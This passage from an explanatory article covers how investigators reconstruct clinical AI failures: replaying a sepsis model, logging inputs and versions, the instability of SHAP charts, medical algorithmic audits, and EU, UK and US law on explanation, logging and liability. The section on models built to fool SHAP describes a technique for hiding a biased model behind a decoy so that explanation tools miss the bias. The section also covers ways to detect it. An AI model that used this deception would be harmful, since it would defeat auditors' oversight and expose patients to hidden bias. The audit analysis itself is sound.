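An earlier alert would have spared this patient only if staff had acted on it in time and the treatment had worked. Suppose that staff on this ward act in time on 60 per cent of alerts, and that prompt treatment would have prevented a third of collapses like this one. The chance that an alert at 14:55 would have spared the patient is then 0.60 × 1/3, or 20 per cent. Both figures have to come from studies of patients and staff. The model's 0.65 is the risk that a patient with both signs deteriorates, and it doesn't measure how many of those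 patients earlier treatment would save.

Deciding whether the model was defective is harder still. It gave the right answer for the inputs it received, and the fault lay in the rule for missing results. The vendor may have written that rule, or the hospital may have added it when it connected the laboratory system. The vendor may have instructed hospitals to wait for the lactate result. These details matter because a manufacturer may be liable when an AI system's failure causes harm, according to NHS Resolution (2026), which handles claims against the health service in England.

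### The record that a replay needs

Luke Barnes died at Royal Papworth Hospital in England after tubing came loose from the device supporting his heart. *Family Calls For Lessons To Be Learned After Inquest Into Death* (Clarke, 2026), an account from the family's solicitors, says the hospital discarded the device before independent experts could examine it. The coroner could not identify why the tubing had come loose. No AI was involved, but a hospital can lose software evidence just as completely by installing an update, without anyone noticing.

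Weightmans advises providers to check whether they could reconstruct an AI tool's role months or years later, including which product and version was running and how it influenced decisions.

| What to store | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| model version | investigators run a newer model and get a different score |
| raw inputs, with times of measurement and of arrival | a late result looks as if it had been there all along |
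| processed inputs, with filled-in values marked | nobody can tell a normal result from a missing one |
| software settings, such as the alert line | investigators know the score but not whether an alert should have sounded |
| reference data for SHAP | the SHAP values change although the prediction does not |
| version and random seed of the explanation software | nobody can reproduce the chart exactly |
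| the screen as it appeared | nobody knows what the clinician could have read |
| the clinician's response | nobody knows whether anyone saw the output, followed it or overrode it |

The random seed is the number software uses to start its sequence of random choices. A method that samples at random repeats its choices when run with the same seed.

Investigators can easily overlook when a laboratory result arrived, because a hospital's record system may file it under the time when the nurse took the blood. Suppose a patient's blood was taken before 14:00 but the result came back afterwards. A month later, an investigator who looks up the data for 14:00 finds a high lactate that the model did not have at the time, runs the model and gets 0.65. The investigator will naturally conclude that the model raised an alert that never reached the ward, and will look for a fault in the paging system.

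All this takes little storage for a model that uses a few dozen measurements. Images, audio and long notes take more, and they raise privacy questions that blood results mostly do not.

### Charts computed after the event

Investigators who have the model and the inputs but not the original SHAP chart can compute a new one, but it may look quite different. The table gives the SHAP values for the late-lactate patient's score of 0.15 against each of the three sets of reference patients used earlier.

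| Reference patients | Base value | Lactate (filled in as normal) | Low pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| a patient with neither sign | 0.05 | 0 | 0.10 |
| general ward | 0.14 | −0.085 | 0.095 |
| intensive care | 0.38 | −0.34 | 0.11 |

The chart the doctor saw that afternoon used the patient with neither sign as its baseline, so it showed no bar for lactate. If an investigator recomputes the values with the intensive care patients as the baseline, a "normal" lactate becomes by far the largest influence on the score. Anyone who mistook the recomputed chart for the original could accuse the doctor of ignoring an obvious warning.

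If the SHAP screen had used the intensive care patients from the start, a nurse who knew that the lactate test was still pending would have seen a bar for lactate and might have asked where the value came from. A label reading "lactate not yet available" would have alerted the nurse more reliably.

A recalculated SHAP chart can differ from the original even when the reference data are the same. The ImmunoScore estimates its SHAP values by random sampling, so recalculating them with another seed can change them slightly and reverse the order of two features whose SHAP values are close. A new release of the explanation software may also treat absent features differently by default. Hospitals should therefore keep the chart that staff saw, and investigators should label any later chart as a new analysis.

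Model updates cause a bigger problem, because the new version may give a different prediction for the same patient. A hospital that had moved from Epic's first sepsis model to its second could not run the new one to find out why the old one had not raised an alert. If hospitals tune a model on their own patients, the vendor's version number is not enough to identify the model used, since two hospitals with the same version can have different models.

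### Systems that write text

A large language model can return different text each time it receives the same input, so a replay shows only what the system might have written. Suppose an AI scribe, which listens to consultations and drafts the notes, leaves out a patient's allergy in 3 per cent of runs on a particular recording. Twenty replays would all include the allergy 54 per cent of the time. Replays that include the allergy are therefore weak evidence that the software didn't omit it originally, and the main evidence is the draft it produced on the day. To estimate how often the omission occurs, investigators also need the recording, the full instructions the software sent to the model, any documents it retrieved, and access to the same model, which the vendor may have withdrawn. If investigators ask the model why it left out the allergy, its answer is newly generated text rather than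 a record of the original run.

The newsletter article *AI Is Already Writing in NHS Records. Who Pays When It’s Wrong?* describes a healthy man in London who was invited to diabetic eye screening in 2025. A nurse who checked his notes with him found a summary by Annie, an Anima Health tool, that listed type 2 diabetes and probable angina and named a "Health Hospital" in "Health City". He had actually gone to hospital with tonsillitis.

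An NHS representative called the episode a one-off human error, saying a member of staff had noticed problems in the draft but got distracted and saved the original instead of the corrected version. This account is compatible with the software also having made an error. Checking both would require the two versions of the summary and a log of who saved which one and when. The nurse could trace the mistake to the tool because its name was in the notes.

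The Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), which investigates patient safety in England without assigning blame, is examining AI scribes in hospitals. HTN's *Investigation launches into use of ambient voice technology in hospitals* (2026) reported the investigation's launch in August. According to HSSIB's *The use of Ambient Voice Technology in hospitals*, the investigators will look at how the tools have contributed or could contribute to harm and who is accountable for their safety. They will use an analysis framework developed for AI systems in general and expect to report in summer 2027.

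### Noticing that software was involved

An investigation can start only if someone suspects the software. Patients and families are often the first to notice harm (Duke-Margolis, 2026), but most clinical AI is invisible to them. The late-lactate patient's family would know that nobody came for three hours, but would have no reason to think a computer had given a score of 0.15. The staff might not know either, because no alert sounded on the ward and they had nothing to report.

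The available figures on AI errors are rough. AuntMinnie's *ECRI expands reporting network to track AI errors in patient care* describes a survey by ECRI, an American patient-safety nonprofit, of 124 people in charge of quality, safety, risk and compliance. Nearly a third had seen an AI output in the past year that they thought was wrong or misleading, and 9 per cent reported that an AI error had reached a patient or affected a care decision. These are shares of respondents, so they don't give an error rate per patient. ECRI has opened its national reporting network to AI errors and near misses and will investigate them.

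Incident reports that become public may contain too little detail to reconstruct what happened. An entry in the AI Incident Database (2026) on a near miss with a sepsis alert at a hospital in Henderson, Nevada, lists the developer and the technology as unknown. The episode happened "a few years" before *Scientific American* reported it, so the database uses the article's publication date as the incident date. Without a product, a version or a date, nobody outside the hospital could begin to find out why the alert appeared. In November 2026, Weightmans still described coroners' reports raising concerns about AI as likely to start appearing.

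### Explanations in a dispute

While a hospital and a vendor are building a tool together, both want its explanations to be informative. Bordt and colleagues call this a cooperative setting and say medical diagnosis is one "to a degree". After a death, the vendor, hospital, doctor and family may each gain from a different account. Bordt and colleagues call settings with such conflicting interests adversarial, and argue that post hoc explanations are unsuitable for them because whoever produces the explanation can choose among many defensible versions.

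In the late-lactate case, for example, a vendor could present the chart on which lactate has a value of zero, and the family's expert could present the one on which it has a value of −0.34. Both would have calculated correctly, and a court would have no technical ground for calling either chart the true one.

Besides the reference patients, a vendor can choose the explanation method and the model. Bordt and colleagues applied four explanation methods to one model's prediction about one person's income, and the results differed on which features mattered most. They also trained a linear regression and a random forest, which combines many decision trees, on the same diabetes data. The two models' predictions matched 94 per cent of the time, but their SHAP values differed for a patient who received the same prediction from both. A vendor could therefore pick the model whose explanations suit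 it better and lose little accuracy.

Another of their experiments bears on whether SHAP charts can reveal a defective model. They trained a classifier on breast cancer data to 96 per cent accuracy, then trained it again on randomly assigned labels, which left it no real pattern to learn. The SHAP charts for the two versions were hard to tell apart. They compared the charts by eye, on a few cases from one dataset, but the result is a good reason not to accept a plausible chart as evidence that a model works. Testing both versions on new patients would quickly show which one was useless.

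Bordt and colleagues conclude that an examiner who is allowed to run the model should do so and ignore the vendor's explanations, because "once we have querying access, the explanations are useless." This is sound advice about a vendor's own charts, but it goes too far if it means that examiners can't use SHAP themselves to decide what to test. Examiners can choose the settings and have no interest in hiding anything.

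How much examiners can do depends on their access, which *Towards algorithm auditing* (Koshiyama, Kazim and colleagues, 2024) divides into seven levels. At the lowest, an auditor sees only how the developers worked and can do little more than complete a checklist. At the third, the auditor can supply inputs and see outputs, which is enough for a replay. The fourth adds the real outcomes, so the auditor can count errors. At the seventh, the developers disclose everything about the model. Even that might not reveal the cause in the late-lactate case, because the rule that filled in "normal" could be in the hospital's own software.

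### Models built to fool SHAP

Besides choosing a convenient chart, a vendor can build a model to deceive the explanation method. SHAP often runs the model on combinations of values that no real person has, and in the earlier example with age and temperature, these combinations hid temperature's effect. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) demonstrates the deception with models designed to exploit such combinations.

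Their construction has three parts: a biased model *f*, a harmless-looking model ψ, and a detector trained to recognise the artificial cases that SHAP generates. The combined model is

e(x) = f(x) if x looks like a real case, and ψ(x) if it looks artificial

Real people get the biased decision. SHAP, which mostly asks about artificial cases, mostly sees the harmless model.

The tests used three datasets. The biased models decided on gender alone for the credit data and on race alone for the other two. The harmless model used one or two decoy features unrelated to the real decision.

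| Data | One decoy: SHAP missed the real feature | Two decoys: SHAP missed it | Combined model agreed with the biased one |
|---|---|---|---|
| reoffending (COMPAS) | 84% | 67% | 91% |
| crime by community | 100% | 71% | 75% |
| German credit | 85% | not tested | 80% |

In the middle columns, "missed" means that SHAP did not rank the feature first. The last column shows that fooling SHAP made the combined model less faithful to *f* than its designers intended. In the crime data, a quarter of real cases did not get the biased decision. LIME was easier to fool. With one decoy, the attack succeeded in 91 to 100 per cent of cases without this loss of faithfulness.

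None of the data were medical, and nothing suggests that a vendor of clinical AI has done this. The attack also works only when artificial cases can be told apart from real ones. It would fail on the two-input model, because each of the four combinations occurs in real patients. A model with 22 correlated laboratory values is far more vulnerable, because many artificial combinations of those values would look unlike any real patient.

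Changing SHAP's settings does little to expose a model built to fool it. Slack and colleagues built their attack with 10 groups of reference cases, and it worked equally well when the examiner used 5 or 15. Running a different method helps somewhat, because models designed to fool LIME did not fool SHAP, and those designed to fool SHAP had mixed success against LIME. *SHLIME* (2025) develops a defence and compares it with the original results on the COMPAS data. Drawing more realistic replacement values should also help, because the attack relies on detecting unrealistic ones, but it brings back the problem of crediting features the model never uses. Bordt and colleagues add that an examiner who can read the code could in principle find such a deliberate trick.

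The most direct test is to compare the combined model's outputs for real patients who are alike except in the suspect feature. The model has to make its biased decisions on real patients, or the deception would serve no purpose. Rerunning the original inputs is safe for the same reason, since they came from a real patient. But when an investigator changes one value, the result may be a patient who could not exist, and a deceptive model could use its harmless half to produce the output. A model not built to deceive may also be unreliable there, because its training data contained nothing similar. When a change produces an odd combination, investigators should look for real patients who come close to it.

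### The medical algorithmic audit

A replay explains one case, so investigators have to look at many to learn whether the fault will recur. *The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) offers a procedure for this, adapted from one that Raji and colleagues designed for AI in general. Hospitals and developers can use it before or after an incident. Marzyeh Ghassemi and Lauren Oakden-Rayner, who co-wrote the paper, had also written the earlier paper that advised against requiring explanations.

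The auditors first establish what the system is for and what effect it should have on care. They then map the path of the data and the clinical task around the model, and list what could go wrong at each point. Next they collect documents, test data, previous evaluations and, if possible, the model itself. They then test the system and decide what to change and when to repeat the audit. Although a hospital usually can't retrain the model as a developer can, it can add human checks, restrict the tool's use or withdraw it. Liu and colleagues think that anyone who can submit new cases and see the outputs gets most of the benefit of seeing a model's code, and that vendors should provide a way to do so.

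The auditors score each risk on its severity, likely frequency and difficulty of detection, then multiply the three scores to decide which risks to examine first. Liu and colleagues warn that the product is arbitrary. It ranks risks against each other, and nobody should use a threshold on it to declare a system safe.

*Towards quality management of artificial intelligence systems for medical applications* shows why the warning is needed. Its worked table scores a faulty prediction caused by improper input at 2 for occurrence, 5 for severity and 3 for detection, a product of 30. A model that is not robust scores 3, 8 and 10, a product of 240. The late lactate is a case of improper input, but neither the screen nor the SHAP chart revealed it, so it should arguably score 10 for detection, which alone would raise its product from 30 to 100.

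Testing is the most important stage before the auditors act on their findings. They examine the system's errors one by one, looking for common features and for surprising errors, such as a fracture detector missing an obvious fracture. They check performance in patient groups chosen in advance and in any groups the errors suggest. They also deliberately try to make the system fail. Small groups can produce false patterns, so Liu and colleagues want auditors to confirm a suspected weakness in a larger sample.

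In the late-lactate case, investigators need to check every patient for whom the software filled in a lactate value. Suppose the software produced 2,000 scores last month and filled in lactate for 400 of them. Of those, 60 results later came back high, and 25 of these patients also had low blood pressure. Once the results arrived, all 25 should have had a score of 0.65, but they got 0.15. The hospital would then know that the fault affects almost one patient a day, which it could not have learned from the original patient's chart. To test the repair, auditors can delete the lactate from old cases and see whether the software still treats the missing value as normal.

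Liu and colleagues include explanations among the materials to collect. They count a correct output as an error if it clearly rests on flawed reasoning, because the same reasoning is likely to fail later. They consider explanation tools weak evidence of risk by themselves but very useful for exploring errors. That seems the right role for SHAP in an investigation. If an auditor calculated SHAP values for the 25 missed patients against the general ward, each would show lactate lowering the risk by 0.085. A reassuring lactate would be odd in so many patients who were short of oxygen, and a careful auditor would check the input log to find out why.

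For a small model, SHAP saves investigators little work. With 22 yes-or-no features, changing each one alone and each pair together takes 253 runs, which a computer can finish quickly. With hundreds of features that can take many values, investigators can't try every change, so it is reasonable to start with the features that have the largest SHAP values. They also need to check other features, because one with a SHAP value of zero can still determine the output.

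A lead from SHAP is useful if rerunning the tool could prove it wrong. In Ibrahim and Hudson's invented case, the lead would be the woman's heart rate, which her beta-blocker had kept normal. Investigators could run the tool again with a heart rate of 115 and everything else unchanged. If the score rose to high risk, they would then check how often the tool had missed sepsis in other patients on beta-blockers. If the score stayed low, her normal heart rate alone could not explain it, and they would turn to her confusion and the other findings.

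## What regulators and courts ask for

Whether investigators can replay a case depends partly on which records the law requires vendors and hospitals to keep, and on who loses in court when those records are missing. The main laws and guidance on clinical AI in the European Union, Britain and the United States set no minimum score for an explanation, in SHAP values or any other unit.

*Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models* finds that neither the EU's AI Act nor the FDA's framework for medical software prescribes an explanation method or a technical minimum. The paper's introduction, however, overstates the AI Act's requirements by describing it as mandating explainability.

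### The AI Act on transparency, oversight and logs

The AI Act's heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems. Most clinical AI falls into this category through device law, because software that is itself a medical device is high-risk if an outside body must assess it before sale. The current device rules require this assessment for most software that informs diagnosis or treatment.

Article 13 of the EU AI Act comes closest to a duty to explain. RGPD's *Article 13 Transparency and provision of information to deployers* quotes the requirement that a high-risk system be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". Deployers are the organisations that use the system, such as hospitals. The maker must also supply instructions for use, and AAI Institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information* lists the parts that bear on explanations: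 what the system can provide to explain its output, how to interpret that output, and the arrangements for human oversight. The Act requires the information on explaining and interpreting outputs only "where applicable", so a maker could argue that a system without an explanation display has nothing to describe.

A SHAP chart can help meet Article 13. A readable points score could also meet it. An opaque model might too, if its instructions state how often a score of 0.65 is right and for which patients staff should not rely on it. The Act does not define "sufficiently transparent", so two inspectors could disagree about all three.

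Article 14 requires that the people who oversee the system be able, in proportion to the risk, to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, override it, and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. It mentions interpretation tools only as an example of what to take into account. A chart could help staff interpret a score and still make them rely on it too much, as explanations did in several of the experiments with clinicians. Adding one therefore does not establish whether a hospital's oversight is adequate.

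Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires makers to test a high-risk system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they have defined beforehand and that suit its purpose. The maker picks the numbers, and nothing in the article requires any of them to measure an explanation. Article 15 requires makers to declare accuracy figures, but it doesn't set a pass mark either. Technical standards written under the Act could be more specific, but they are late. A number in one would matter because makers who follow an official standard are presumed to comply.

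Article 12 is more useful to an investigator. According to the European Commission's *Article 12*, high-risk systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* lists purposes for the logs, including identifying situations in which the system may present a risk and helping the maker monitor it after sale. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, the article also sets minimum log contents, such as the input that led to a match and the people who checked it, but it sets none for clinical AI. In the late-lactate case, a log could therefore contain every run and every score but not show that the software had filled in "normal". A lawyer could argue that filling in a missing result is a risky situation the logs are meant to identify, but the article does not list it as something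 to record.

The Act also requires makers and deployers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. Many families will not have found a lawyer within six months, so the logs may be deleted before a lawyer can request them.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs, times and model versions are inadequate where people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from confused roles, weak oversight or errors that nobody corrected. On the ward with the late lactate, a log that covered such failures would have to show whether anyone opened the patient's record that afternoon.

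### When the duties begin

The Article 13 duties apply to high-risk AI in medical devices from August 2028, not August 2026 as some papers state. The Act as a whole began to apply on 2 August 2026, but its original text gave high-risk AI in regulated products another year. The European Parliament and Council added a further year by amending the Act in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), citing delays to standards and to the national authorities that will enforce the rules. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Arnold & Porter's *Virtual and Digital Health digest* (2026).

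| Date | What happens under the amended Act |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | the Act's general starting date |
| 2 August 2027 | deadline for the Commission to specify where product law can replace some of the Act's duties |
| 2 December 2027 | duties begin for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, which include emergency patient triage |
| 2 August 2028 | duties begin for high-risk AI in products such as medical devices |
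| 2 August 2030 | deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

A maker that has lawfully sold one unit of a model before the duties begin can keep selling that type without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. A private hospital could therefore use a sepsis tool first sold in July 2028 for years without the logs that Article 12 requires. The 2030 deadline limits this for systems intended for public authorities, which may include some public hospitals. The exemption also gives makers a reason to put off a major redesign, even when an old model needs one.

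The duties in their present form may never apply to medical devices. The amended Act lets the Commission limit specific requirements, including those in Articles 12 to 14, where device law already gives equal or better protection. A separate Commission proposal of 16 December 2025 would go further by moving medical devices to Section B of Annex I, the part of the AI Act's product list where Articles 12, 13 and 14 do not apply directly. The proposal would also simplify the device rules. *Medical devices* (Amand-Eeckhout, 2026) reports that an earlier evaluation found unnecessary costs and administrative bottlenecks in the existing rules.

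The 2026 amendment has already moved machinery to Section B and ordered the Commission to write matching AI requirements into machinery law by August 2028, so moving a product there does not have to leave it without AI rules. If devices were moved too, their requirements would depend on what the Commission wrote.

The European Parliament's public health committee adopted its position on the device proposal on 3 December 2026, by 28 votes to 3 with 6 abstentions. According to caleaeuropeana.ro's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*, the committee supports removing requirements duplicated in the AI Act and device law, and wants the Commission to draw up rules tailored to AI devices. It also wants hospitals to have rules on documentation and human oversight for high-risk devices. The full Parliament is due to vote between 14 and 17 December and can then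 start negotiating with the member states, which are still working out their own position, according to AboutPharma's *Revisione Mdr-Ivdr*. A maker planning a product for 2028 can't yet know which law will set its logging requirements.

### What a patient can ask to have explained

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that a deployer bases on a high-risk system listed in Annex III (Springlex, *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, 2024). The right applies when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or rights. The deployer must then give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

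Annex III includes emergency patient triage but not clinical AI in general. The woman in Ibrahim and Hudson's invented case could have relied on this right if she had gone to an emergency department in the EU after it took effect, but the late-lactate patient could not, because that patient was already on a ward. The hospital would have to explain to the woman what part the tool played and why staff decided as they did, but it would not have to show how much each of her measurements contributed to the score. The postponement does not mention Article 86 by name, but the right depends on rules for classifying systems as high-risk that start on 2 December 2027, so it probably has little force before then. Under Article 86, the right also does not apply where other EU law already provides it.

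The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted those words in February 2025, in case C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied, clear enough for them to understand which of their data the assessment had used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough.

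The court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how much the result would have changed with different data. SHAP values often cannot show this, but rerunning the model with changed inputs can. For the patient with both signs in the two-input model, the hospital could report that the alert would not have sounded if the blood pressure had been normal.

The ruling also limits trade secret claims. A company that considers the information secret must submit it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the individual's. If this law had applied, the vendor in Ibrahim and Hudson's case could not simply have declined, as it did, to explain how its model weighed the inputs.

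Whether this right applies to clinical AI depends on how staff use the score. The right covers decisions based solely on automated processing, but the same court ruled in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a score can itself count as such a decision if someone else relies heavily on it. The right probably doesn't apply when a doctor examines the patient and treats the score as one finding among several, but it might when staff work through a queue in order of the software's scores.

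### Liability when the record is missing

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and lets people claim compensation for death or injury caused by a defective product without proving that the maker was careless. Claimants still have to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. With clinical AI, the maker holds most of the evidence, and the directive addresses this in two ways.

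First, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence it holds once the claimant has presented enough to make the claim plausible. The order must be proportionate and protect trade secrets, and the court can require the maker to present the evidence in a form people can easily understand.

The directive also tells courts when to presume what the claimant has to prove:

- **The maker fails to disclose.** The court presumes that the product was defective.
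- **The product breaks a mandatory safety requirement** meant to prevent this kind of harm. The court again presumes a defect. The directive's preamble gives the example of a product that lacks the logging functions the law requires.
- **An obvious malfunction causes the damage** in foreseeable use. The court presumes a defect here too.
- **The product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect.** The court presumes that the defect caused the damage.
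- **Proof is excessively difficult** despite disclosure, especially because the product is technically complex. If the claimant shows that a defect or a causal link is likely, the court presumes it.

The maker can try to rebut any of these presumptions. The preamble adds that claimants in a case about AI don't have to explain the system's technical characteristics to show that proof is excessively difficult.

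Suppose the late-lactate patient's family sues the vendor. They can show that both signs were on record by 14:55 and that no alert sounded. If the vendor has the input log and refuses to produce it, the court presumes a defect. If the vendor produces it, the log shows that the software filled in the lactate value, and the dispute turns to who wrote that rule. If the vendor never built a log that the law required, the court also presumes a defect. Until the AI Act's logging duty reaches devices in 2028, the family would have to find a logging requirement elsewhere or base the presumption on the difficulty of proof.

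A gap in a vendor's records therefore weakens its position in court. The vendor can avoid this without any explanation method by keeping the inputs, model version and settings needed to rerun the model. A SHAP chart would help its defence little, even if the chart scored well for faithfulness or stability.

A complete record can also defeat the family's claim. On the figures used earlier, an alert at 14:55 would have had a 20 per cent chance of preventing the collapse, so the vendor could argue that the patient would probably have collapsed anyway. English negligence law applies a similar test strictly. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a delayed cancer diagnosis had cut a man's chance of long-term survival from 42 to 25 per cent. He recovered no damages for the lost chance because, even with prompt treatment, he would more likely than not have died.

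The directive applies mainly to makers. A hospital that only uses the software is not liable under it, but one that substantially modifies the product may count as its maker. If the hospital wrote the rule that filled in missing lactate values, the hospital and the vendor would probably dispute whether that was a substantial modification. Other claims against hospitals depend on national negligence law. The Commission proposed a second directive to ease the burden of proof in such claims when AI was involved, but withdrew it in 2025.

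### Adverse inferences and who takes the blame

Courts outside the directive can draw an adverse inference from missing evidence, meaning that they assume it would have counted against the party responsible for its absence. In *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet* (2010), a seaman claimed that noise on the company's ships had damaged his hearing, and the company had never measured the noise. The English Court of Appeal held that a defendant whose breach of duty makes a fact hard to prove risks adverse findings about it. A hospital that breached a duty to keep its sepsis tool's inputs could face the same reasoning. The inference is weaker without such a duty, which is one reason a precise logging rule would matter more in court than Article 12's general one.

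American federal courts set a stricter test for presuming that lost electronic records were unfavourable. A judge can order measures to cure the harm to the other side, but can tell a jury to make that presumption only after finding that the party meant to deprive its opponent of the records. A routine software update that overwrote the old model would not usually meet that test.

A court could in principle go further and draw the inference from opacity itself, on the ground that the vendor chose a design nobody can explain and is best placed to test it. That would push vendors to build readable models. But a vendor that has kept everything needed for a replay has not deprived the court of evidence, because the opposing expert can find the fault by replay, as the investigators did with the late lactate. An inference from opacity would penalise this vendor as heavily as one that had deleted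 its logs, so it would give vendors no reason to keep their logs.

Explanations can also change who gets blamed. If the nurse had seen a bar on the chart for a lactate that was still pending, the vendor could argue that the nurse could have caught the error. The clinician experiments suggest that people often miss errors even when an explanation shows them, so a compulsory chart could expose staff to more criticism without making them much better at spotting mistakes. The Product Liability Directive limits the effect on patients, because the maker of a defective product can't reduce what it owes an injured person by pointing to someone else's mistake, though it may try to recover part of the money from the hospital.

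### Britain

The AI Act does not apply to tools used only in Great Britain, but makers that also sell in the EU will have to follow it. British device law comes from the MHRA, whose AI Airlock lets makers and regulators test solutions to problems that existing rules handle badly. The Airlock's 2025 report on explainability favours showing feature weightings where possible. This advice supports displays like SHAP's but sets no minimum score. The National Commission on regulating AI in healthcare, set up by the MHRA, made its recommendations in September 2026. The MHRA accepted all of them, but makers will have to follow them only once they become regulations or conditions of approval.

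Some software that can harm patients is outside medical device law. According to Arnold & Porter's summary of new MHRA guidance on ambient voice tools, an AI scribe that only transcribes or summarises a conversation for a clinician is not a medical device, but one that suggests a diagnosis or treatment is. The scribe in the earlier example, which sometimes left out a patient's allergy, would probably not count as a device. The NHS standards that require a hazard log and a safety case could still apply to it.

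### The United States

In the United States, whether the FDA regulates clinical software as a device depends partly on whether the software explains its recommendations. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts decision-support software for health professionals if it meets several conditions. For example, it must not analyse medical images or signals, and it must let professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations so that they need not rely primarily on the software. Because a good enough explanation can help a product avoid FDA review, makers have a commercial reason to provide one.

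This works for a program that recommends a drug and cites the guideline it used. It works poorly for a model made of a thousand decision trees, because a SHAP chart lists the inputs that moved the score but gives the doctor no way to check whether they should have. The FDA's guidance on the exemption, finalized in 2022 and revised in January 2026, has never tied it to an explanation score. The 2022 version listed sepsis alarm software as an example of a device, on the grounds that professionals making urgent decisions may have no time to review the basis for a recommendation.

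For software that does count as a device, the FDA asks for information in broad terms. In 2024 it published transparency principles with the MHRA and Health Canada, under which makers should communicate a device's intended use, development, performance and, "when available", its logic. The agency's January 2025 draft guidance on AI devices includes a sample model card, which briefly summarizes what a model is for, how its makers tested it and where it may fail. The closest thing to a numerical requirement is still the reproducibility test in the ImmunoScore's file, but its limits come from testing a single product and do not bind other makers.

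The 2022 guidance on decision support also advises makers to have their software's output flag missing, corrupted or unexpected input data. In the late-lactate case, a label marking the lactate as missing would have followed that advice.
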